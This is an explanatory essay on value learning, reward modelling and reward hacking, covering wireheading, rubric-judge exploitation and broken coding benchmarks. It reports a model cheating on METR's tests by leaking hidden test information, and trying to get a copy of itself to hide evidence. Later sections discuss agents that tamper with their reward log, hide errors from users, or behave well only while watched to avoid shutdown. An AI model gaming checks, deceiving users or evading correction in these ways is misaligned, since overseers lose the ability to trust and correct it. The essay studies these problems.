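# Optimising what a user values instead of a reward from the world

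## What does it mean to optimise what a user values?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. For some tasks, the score comes from events or a mechanical check, such as a win in a game or a program verifying a proof. For many others, no such check exists, and the only standard for a good result is what a person, the user, values. The user can judge a result by rating it, choosing it over another or commenting on it. A system that optimises what the user values has to work out the standard behind those judgements and act on it. Researchers call building such systems value learning.

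In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert warns that papers in the field do not always distinguish between two meanings of "value", a numerical estimate of future reward and a moral or ethical principle. In value learning, what a user values is broader than her moral or ethical principles. It covers any standard her judgements express, even a liking for short paragraphs.

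### When the rules settle the reward

An agent is whatever does the choosing, and the environment is everything it acts on and observes. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for picking an action in each state. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to taking a given action in a given state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward:

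$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\; s_0, \pi\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all randomness, including any in the policy. Many versions also multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. In Murphy's example, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

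Chess fits this scheme completely. The state is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and the policy is a way of playing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the agent a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. Every move before the last therefore has a reward of 0, and the total reward for a game is the reward for its result. A policy that wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10% has an expected total reward of 0.5 per game.

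The rules of a game settle what counts as winning before training begins, so all of the difficulty lies in playing well. Nobody has to decide whether the twentieth move was good, though the training procedure does have to determine which moves brought about the result (the credit assignment problem), and that can be very hard. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which argues that rewards should come from the environment instead of from human "prejudgement", describes such simulated tasks as closed problems with precisely defined rewards.

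The formula doesn't specify where $R$ comes from. In Murphy's account of fully observed environments, the reward comes from the environment. In his more general account of an agent, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its own state with its goal. In either case, somebody has to supply the function or the goal, as the rulebook already does for chess.

### A standard the user cannot write down

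Suppose a user asks an assistant for a report on a city's flood defences, and it writes two drafts. She is fairly confident that the second is better. When asked what rule she used, she says a report should be accurate, easy to follow and not too long. Then she reads another draft that meets all three criteria and still misses the point. Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. A reader can prefer one poem but can't check that preference against a fact, as they could check an answer to the question of who is president of the United States.

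Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the user in such cases as having only an "implicit understanding" of the objective. She applies a standard when she judges results, but she has never stated it and perhaps could not. Native speakers can likewise reject an ungrammatical sentence without being able to cite the rule it breaks. Leike and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by machine learning's success with other fuzzy concepts. For example, systems have learned to tell cats from dogs from labelled pictures, without a formal definition of either animal. The analogy holds only if the user has a standard to learn, which is more plausible for recognising cats than for judging whether a report is good.

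She could write down as much of the rule as she can and let the assistant earn points for each item it satisfies. Developers train models this way, using written lists of criteria called rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the practice on medical questions. When a rubric simply adds up points, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The reminder is much easier for the model, which can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that the decision requires. The researchers also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrases that kept the meaning changed it by about one point. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, but naming only the general topic didn't raise it. A rubric for the flood report could have the same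 problem. "Cites at least ten sources" is easy to write down and satisfy, but the user wanted someone to notice that one of the ten is wrong.

The report differs from the chess game in three ways. The most obvious is that nothing in the world registers a score when the assistant finishes a draft. Some related quantities can be measured, such as the word count or the share of citations that lead to a real document, but the user would not accept any of them as what she meant by a good report. Leike and colleagues point out that real-world tasks in general, from answering emails to running a business, do not come with a reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Only the user can therefore judge a draft, and she works slowly. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, while she might get through a dozen pairs of drafts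 in an afternoon.

The assistant also has to infer the standard, and a single judgement is not enough to identify it. She may have preferred the second draft because it was shorter, because it put its conclusion first, or because it agreed with what she already thought about flood walls. All three explanations fit her choice, but they lead to different predictions about the next pair. A chess agent is often unsure who stands better in a position, but it can play the game out and get a result under the rules, whereas the assistant can only get further judgements.

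The system can also influence the person whose values it is meant to optimise. A chess agent's play doesn't change the rules of chess, but an assistant's report is meant to change what the user believes. A draft that leaves her with a false belief may please her more than one that corrects it. After a year of reading the assistant's reports, she may have come to regard its habits as good writing. Lambert observes that the designers of reinforcement learning assumed the same state and action would always return the same reward, whereas people's preferences drift with experience. According to the entry on value learning at LessWrong, a discussion site, human values are somewhat changeable, and a powerful system could itself affect them.

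### Reward as target, observation as evidence

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that these agents would often conflict with people, who do not have that goal. He instead proposed agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided that their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Leike and colleagues credit him with the first formal treatment of the problem of aligning an agent with human intentions.

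Suppose the user of the report-writing assistant marks each report out of ten. A reward maximiser's goal is a high mark. It could get a ten by writing a good report, but in principle it could also use any other method that produces a ten, including tampering with the mark itself, which researchers call wireheading. A value learner treats the mark as evidence of what the user values. A ten from her raises the probability that she values reports like this one. If the designers have described the evidence correctly, a ten that the assistant entered on her behalf should not raise that probability at all.

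Everitt and Hutter set out the difference for an agent that takes a single action $a$, leading to a state $s$ and an observed reward $r$. The reward maximiser scores the action by

$$\sum_{s,r} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,r$$

and an agent with a utility function $u$ over states of the world scores it by

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

The second expression no longer includes the observed reward. In chess, this is the difference between trying to make one's sensors report a win and trying to reach a winning position on the board. However, someone must now write $u$ by hand. This is easy for chess, but the user could not do it for the flood report.

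Dewey's move is to keep the utility function but leave it uncertain. His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions $U$. Each assigns a number to a whole interaction history $h$, the complete record of what the agent does and observes. The agent also has a probability for each candidate given the history. In slightly simplified notation, after a history so far of $h_{<k}$ it picks the action

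$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

The inner sum scores one possible future under each candidate and averages the scores, weighting each candidate by its probability given the evidence in that future. The outer sum averages the results over futures, weighting each future by how likely it is if the agent takes action $a$. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on the proposal, illustrates the rule with a drone that could deliver a sandwich to either the customer's home or workplace.

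Suppose the assistant thinks the user wants either a short report (probability 0.6) or a thorough one (0.4). A short draft is worth 10 points if she wants short and 2 if she wants thorough, which averages to 6.8. A long draft is worth 4 and 9, which averages to 6.0. If the assistant has to guess, it should write the short one. But it could first show her a sample page of each and ask which she wants. If taking up her time subtracts one point and her answer settles the matter, the assistant ends with 9 in the first case and 8 in the second, an average of 8.6. Asking scores higher because the weights $P(U \mid h)$ depend on the history at the end, which includes her answer. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares such a system to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while trying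 to find out more.

Almost everything now depends on $P(U \mid h)$, the account of how observations bear on values, which the formula takes as given. Everitt and Hutter write that the designer of a value learner has to specify it, and they count Dewey's paper among the suggestions that have been "speculative or vague" about how to do so. Theorists have still kept working with utilities over whole histories. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent, to a wider class of utility functions over histories. To do this, they have to decide what a history is worth when some of the agent's hypotheses predict only its beginning, a gap that some readers of the theory interpret as a chance of death.

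### Judgements, reward model, policy

In practice, people have mostly used a simpler method, which Leike and colleagues call reward modelling. It begins by collecting judgements. For example, the user of the report assistant might compare a few hundred pairs of drafts and mark the better one in each. She could instead score drafts, or demonstrate the task by writing reports herself, but a demonstration, unlike a comparison, requires her to know roughly how to do the task well.

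The next step is to fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a draft and returns a number. Training adjusts the function until the drafts she preferred mostly get the higher numbers. The function also returns a number for drafts she has never seen.

Reinforcement learning comes in only after this. The assistant writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The expected total reward is defined as in chess, except that the reward model replaces $R$. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. In their proposal, the two run at the same time. The user keeps giving feedback as the policy improves, so the reward model also receives judgements on newer drafts.

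Separating the reward model from the policy has practical advantages. The user does not have to judge every draft, which matters because reinforcement learning can require weeks of experience even for an Atari game. She also does not have to work out which paragraph ruined a report, because the training procedure handles credit assignment. If the assistant goes wrong, its developers can ask whether the reward model failed to capture what she values or the policy failed to follow the reward model.

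The scheme depends on two assumptions, which Leike and colleagues state openly. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The second is that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it, so a user who could not have written the flood report can still train an assistant to write it. They concede that the second assumption fails for some tasks. Judging a bare yes or no is no easier than answering the question, though it becomes easier if the user also asks for an explanation.

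The pipeline only partly follows Dewey's formula. While the developers fit the reward model, they treat the user's judgements as evidence about an unknown standard. Afterwards, a single learned function usually replaces the whole pool of candidates, and the policy maximises that function's output much as a chess agent maximises wins. The assistant in the worked example had a reason to ask because it was uncertain, and that uncertainty is lost unless the designers take steps to keep it.

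### The reward hypothesis

Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a suitable reward function always exists, as long as acceptable behaviour is possible. They collect every history in which the agent behaves acceptably, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in the collection. The proof doesn't help find this function, but it raises the broader question of whether every goal can be expressed as a reward.

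Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. This is the reward hypothesis, which also appears in the standard textbook he wrote with Andrew Barto. In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors made a related, bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton has also defended the reward hypothesis as an account of people. Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas agreed in a 2023 discussion that the hypothesis has a fundamental role in explaining moral thinking and decisions, but differed over how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

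Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirm the claim nor reject it. They work out what a goal must be like for it to hold. A goal, for them, is a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and they begin with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed.
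- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

With these four axioms, the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. It says that when the same step is added to the start of two histories, the preference between them must keep its direction and shrink by a factor, the discount, that depends only on that step.

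Their result also covers goals that belong to a designer and not to the agent, just as the goals here belong to the user and not to her assistant. It concerns the form a goal can take, whether the number comes from a chess result or a model of somebody's judgements. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which restates the hypothesis as a claim about any goal a designer might conceive, points out that this form excludes pairs of outcomes that nobody can rank and goods with no common scale. A user's standard breaks the first axiom if she finds one draft more honest and the other more useful, and declines to say which is better overall. If she can only answer "first", "second" or "equal" when comparing them, the reward model will learn from whichever answer she picks.

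## Can reward from the world replace a person's judgement?

If nobody can measure a user's values directly, an obvious response is to train on something that can be measured. Silver and Sutton argue for doing this with AI systems in general. They expect these systems to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their own actions, and think that systems trained on people's ratings can't get far beyond what people already know. Sutton made a related argument in a short 2019 essay. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he claimed that the biggest leaps in AI came from machines improving themselves with massive computing power, not from human insight.

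### The ceiling on prejudgement

An expert usually rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Her rating reflects what she already believes about health. If the best available plan looks wrong to her, the assistant gets a low score for suggesting it and learns to stop proposing it. Collecting more of her ratings would not help, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce her mistake more closely.

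They argue that an agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and observing what happened. A system that learns only from human answers and human approval cannot do the same.

Their best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, found strategies that changed how people play. If a strong player of the time had graded each move, they might well have marked down some of those strategies. AlphaProof, a later system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International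 Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton point out that people already measure many things outside games and mathematics, including costs, exam results, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. They also count some reports from users. Someone who has eaten a cake can tell the assistant whether it was tasty, which they think is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. This verdict is still a judgement, but a better informed one, so they object to judging a plan before its results are in, not to human judgement as such.

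### "Improve my fitness"

No single measurement captures what a user wants, and Silver and Sutton don't claim that one does. They propose a reward function that the user can adjust. It is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns a number. If she says "improve my fitness", it might combine her heart rate, her sleep and the steps she takes. They leave the form of the combination open, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

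$$R_w = w_1 \cdot \text{heart} + w_2 \cdot \text{sleep} + w_3 \cdot \text{steps}$$

Each term in $R_w$ is a score computed from sensor readings. Learning happens at two levels. At the lower level, the assistant tries suggestions and learns which ones raise $R_w$. It can do this all day without anyone judging the results. At the upper level, the user occasionally says how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the weights $w$ so that pursuing $R_w$ will satisfy her more.

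Suppose the weights start out favouring steps. The assistant soon has her walking 20,000 a day, and she complains of sore knees and tiredness, so the system moves weight from steps to sleep. Her one complaint changes the reward calculated from thousands of later sensor readings, so a little human data could support a lot of automatic learning.

Silver and Sutton also regard this as a safety measure. If an agent set to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward function could change before the agent consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and add that the measure offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

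In a footnote, they mention that one could instead treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective, and the measured signals as an internal reward built to achieve it. This would make the scheme a form of value learning, in which the weights are a guess at what she values that can only be expressed in terms of what a sensor records. Her judgement still sets the objective, but she uses it less often, and on results instead of proposals.

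### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents the goals their designers intend. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful future agents will learn mainly from experience. But he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such agents safe, and that the one proposed in “The Era of Experience” would fail.

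He first argues that the agent could game the measurements. If "steps" means those recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could raise its reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could lengthen the user's sleep by drugging her, or bribe whoever administers her Spanish exam. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming, and Google DeepMind (2020) had already collected about 60 examples of it from artificial agents. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward gives the agent another measurement to game, since it could flatter or pressure her into reporting that she is happy.

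Byrnes doesn't think adjustable weights help. He imagines a reward function with 100 coefficients, one for each measured input, and a second learning system that sets them according to the user's feedback. If every possible setting would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among them. Most of the argument depends on that premise, which Byrnes supports with examples and an offer to show how any proposed reward function would fail, but doesn't prove. Whether the premise holds also depends on how powerful the agent is. For an assistant that can only send reminders, a reward based on a sensible mix of sleep and steps may be safe.

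Byrnes also considers how an agent evaluates plans it has never tried. Many reinforcement learning agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which learns to predict future reward ("value" in the technical sense). A new plan has not yet produced any reward, so the agent has to rely on the critic's prediction. Training keeps that prediction close to the true reward in familiar situations, but it can be wrong about an unusual plan, and a creative agent will come up with unusual plans. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would register the drug as good, but they predict that taking it would be bad and act on the prediction. Some people with alcohol addiction even take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. An artificial agent might similarly edit a reward function that its designers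 were relying on. The critic would ordinarily learn from a bad result, but that would be too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward.

This leaves correction by trial and error. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well and will keep working for some time. It stops working once an agent plans well enough to anticipate being switched off and work around it. Such an agent could behave well only while people are watching. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he explains that penalties might not prevent this, because a reward function that depends only on outward behaviour can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

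These arguments rest on different assumptions. Gaming a measurement requires only an imperfect measurement and a system that optimises it, although the more extreme examples require an agent with real power over people. The point about new plans assumes an agent that plans by consulting a learned critic. The argument that trial and error breaks down assumes an agent that plans far ahead in the real world and is skilled enough to hide it. Byrnes says explicitly that he means future agents of this kind, not the language models of 2025, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from human text. In a comment on the post, he expected trial and error to keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, and he thought companies would soon fix that model's dishonesty.

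He also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. He grants that this might remove much of the incentive to seize control. It would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from such agents.

### Answers a program can check

Developers already train language models on reward from the world in mathematics and programming, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual checks. A program either compares the model's answer with a known correct one or runs its code against a set of tests. For a correct answer $y$ and a model's answer $\hat{y}$, the reward is

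$$r = \text{match}(y, \hat{y}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. The method calculates an "advantage" for each attempt by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the attempt's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. No person has to read any of the 16 attempts, so the method can run on every problem that has an answer to check against.

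People still have to decide what the program checks. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) traces the rewards in several well-known systems back to their designers. Even for Go, the researchers had to adopt rules that give every finished game a computable score, because it isn't always clear when a game has ended or who has won. For the video game Dota 2, expert players chose which events to reward and weighted them partly by opinion. Training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower. In the racing game Gran Turismo, an agent rewarded for its progress around the track learned to stay behind a fast opponent rather than risk a collision, so its designers added a reward for overtaking. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes this kind of tinkering as normal practice.

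Mathematics leaves less room for this, but still some. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind, or that the question was worth asking. A check on the final answer alone will also pass a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers work that adds written criteria to penalise such reasoning.

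### When the tests are wrong

Software tests look like one of the most objective checks available. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and has to fix the code. The model passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests, including tests that the rest of the code still works. To select the benchmark's 500 problems, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates in 2024, with three engineers checking each one, and kept the best.

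OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, not counting any flawed problems outside the audit.

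In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required things that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three bugs.

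Some models passed anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled that a required but unmentioned parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. The fix was correct and passed the tests, so the benchmark counted it as evidence of skill.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit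 that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

OpenAI's two sets of figures together imply that the best model passed at least 56 broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. It may have passed some of the broken ones because their tests let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the automated pipeline in 4.1%. It may have passed others by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

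Both benchmarks were built to measure models, and the same errors would do more damage in tests used as a training reward. Tests that are too strict would penalise good code, and tests that are too weak would train the model to leave work unfinished.

### Eleven hours or 270

Even with sound tests, somebody has to decide which ways of passing them count. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

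In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected more cheating than for any other public model tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with such attempts:

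| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. More runs would not settle which rule to use, because the rules measure different things. A user who wants working software would presumably count an extracted answer as a failure, but somebody worried about what the model could do to a computer system might find that answer very informative.

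Byrnes expected companies to fix this sort of behaviour soon, but the result shows that it had not gone away more than a year later. METR adds that OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and disclosed this, but says it might worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A developer who sees less cheating after a round of training can't assume that the model is cheating less, though none of this shows that the model plans around correction in the way Byrnes describes.

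### Rubrics and model judges

Most of what users ask for has no answer key. Since 2025, a popular substitute has been to write a rubric for each request and have a language model judge whether a response meets each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. A checkable answer is the special case of one item and a mechanical judge. With many items and a language model as the judge, the reward is a prediction of what a careful person would decide, broken into pieces.

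The method can improve a model's answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, each with 7 to 20 criteria. In their best version, the judge was given the whole rubric and produced one overall score. The resulting model did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than one trained on the judge's overall score without a rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well. Expert knowledge also helped. In a separate test, models trained with rubrics that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

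The medical gains are hard to interpret because the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and evaluation. If the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in training, those mistakes could also have raised its final score. The gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have known answers.

A year later, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how serious the problem is. They trained models against one judge and had a panel of three stronger models check its decisions. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science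 questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% and 19–28% respectively, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion.

Better judges help a great deal, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a further problem they did not solve. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained system, while models that graded without it preferred the original. The trained system's responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't cover.

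*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern over the course of training. On medical questions that the model had not trained on, the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A stronger judge's score for the same responses peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A judge that was merely harsher would have given lower scores throughout, but those scores would still have risen. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random portion of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't count on any one criterion being rewarded. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Scores still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubrics before training starts.

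*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the difficulty into an equation. The judge's score is the true quality of the response, plus a term for the judge's biases, plus random noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Training raises $J$, and reward hacking occurs when the increase comes from $B$. Long or flattering answers typically raise $B$. The experiments estimate $r_{\text{true}}$ with stronger models, which are only stand-ins. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. That is respectable, but the human graders were also applying a rubric, and none of them was the user who had asked the question.

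### What the check leaves out

Reward from the world can replace the user's judgement when she wants only to pass the check that determines the reward. Someone who wants to win at chess, or to know whether a precisely stated theorem has a proof, loses nothing if no person grades the attempts. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest here, because the system can be rewarded for finding a move or a proof that every expert would have dismissed.

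In programming, good tests come close to replacing a person's judgement, but a stronger model may find a gap in them that no earlier model found, and exploiting that gap can become the easiest way to pass. Developers therefore still need engineers to read some of the passing solutions and repair the tests when they find a shortcut. This saves a lot of work, because the engineers judge far fewer results than if they graded everything.

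Fitness measurements are useful evidence about something the user cares about, and they can reveal her mistakes as well as the assistant's. She may feel sure that a routine is working when her resting heart rate has not changed in months. But she still has to say whether this was the kind of fitness she wanted and whether it was worth the early mornings. The two-level scheme relies on her reports for that, so their quality limits how well it works.

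The report on the city's flood defences has no comparable measurement. A severe flood might show whether its warnings were right, but perhaps not for decades, and even a sound report can assign a low probability to something that then happens. Only the user can judge whether the report identified the right problem, so the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe applies in full. If she can't recognise the better of two analyses, training on her ratings will teach the assistant to write the worse one.

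## How can a system pursue what the user values rather than the user's report of it?

The assistant that writes the flood report sees only its user's typed rating, which a computer stores in a log. A capable system might tamper with the log, so its designers have to decide exactly what it should maximise. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) sorts the options into three designs.

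A reward maximiser, the standard design in reinforcement learning, picks the action with the highest predicted reward:

$$\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[\,r_{\text{later}} \mid a\,]$$

An observation-utility agent predicts the history $h$ that would follow each action and scores it with the utility function it has at the time of deciding:

$$\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[\,u_{\text{now}}(h) \mid a\,]$$

Dewey's value learner is an agent of this kind, with an average over candidate functions in place of a single $u$.

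An approval-directed agent does not score futures. It estimates how highly the user would rate the action itself if she considered it now:

$$\arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[\,\text{approval}_{\text{now}}(a)\,]$$

What happens after the action counts only as far as she would take it into account in her rating.

### Four plans for one report

An invented example shows how much these designs can differ. Suppose the assistant is considering four plans for the flood report and can predict three scores out of ten for each: the rating that will end up in the log, how satisfied the user will be after reading the report, and how highly she would rate the plan today if she had a full description of it, including the parts she would never notice in the finished report.

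| Plan | Logged rating | Later satisfaction | Present approval of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an honest draft | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Write a draft that hides an error | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Alter the log | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Use a sound but unfamiliar method | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The reward maximiser alters the log because that gives it a ten. An observation-utility agent whose utility function is the user's later satisfaction gains nothing from altering the log, because the user would still have a mediocre report. It hides the error instead. She never finds out, so she is more satisfied than she would have been with the honest draft.

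The approval-directed agent writes the honest draft because the user would object to a hidden error if someone told her about it beforehand. But it also doesn't use the unfamiliar method, which would have given her a better report. She can't tell from a description whether the method works, so she gives it a four.

These results depend on the set-up. The observation-utility agent hides the error only because its utility function is her satisfaction. A function that measured the soundness of the report would reject that plan, but nobody knows how to write one. The approval-directed agent is honest only because each plan is described completely. If the description left out the error, she might approve of the dishonest draft as much as she would enjoy reading it.

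### The easy problem and the hard problem

Demski calls the altered log an instance of the "easy problem of wireheading". Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this problem with a reward button in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on. Programmers press the button when the agent does something they like. A clever enough agent will try to take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want.

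The programmers could move the button into a box inside the agent. The box might be intelligent, predict what people would want to reward, and punish any attempt to tamper with it. An agent that maximises the box's output still gains by taking over the box, but it loses this incentive if it instead uses the box to evaluate its plans. The current, unchanged box then evaluates the plan "change the box so that it always gives ten", and gives it a low score because it leads to a future with a broken box and no useful work. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this one change removes the problem when every patch to the reward maximiser fails.

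The "hard problem" is choosing the utility function. If the present utility function refers to the user's satisfaction, a future in which the assistant has fooled her scores well by that function, even if nobody has tampered with it. Adding uncertainty about the utility function doesn't help unless the designers can also specify how to learn it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They seek what they call a stable pointer to value, a way for the system to refer to what a person values without gaining anything by interfering with that person.

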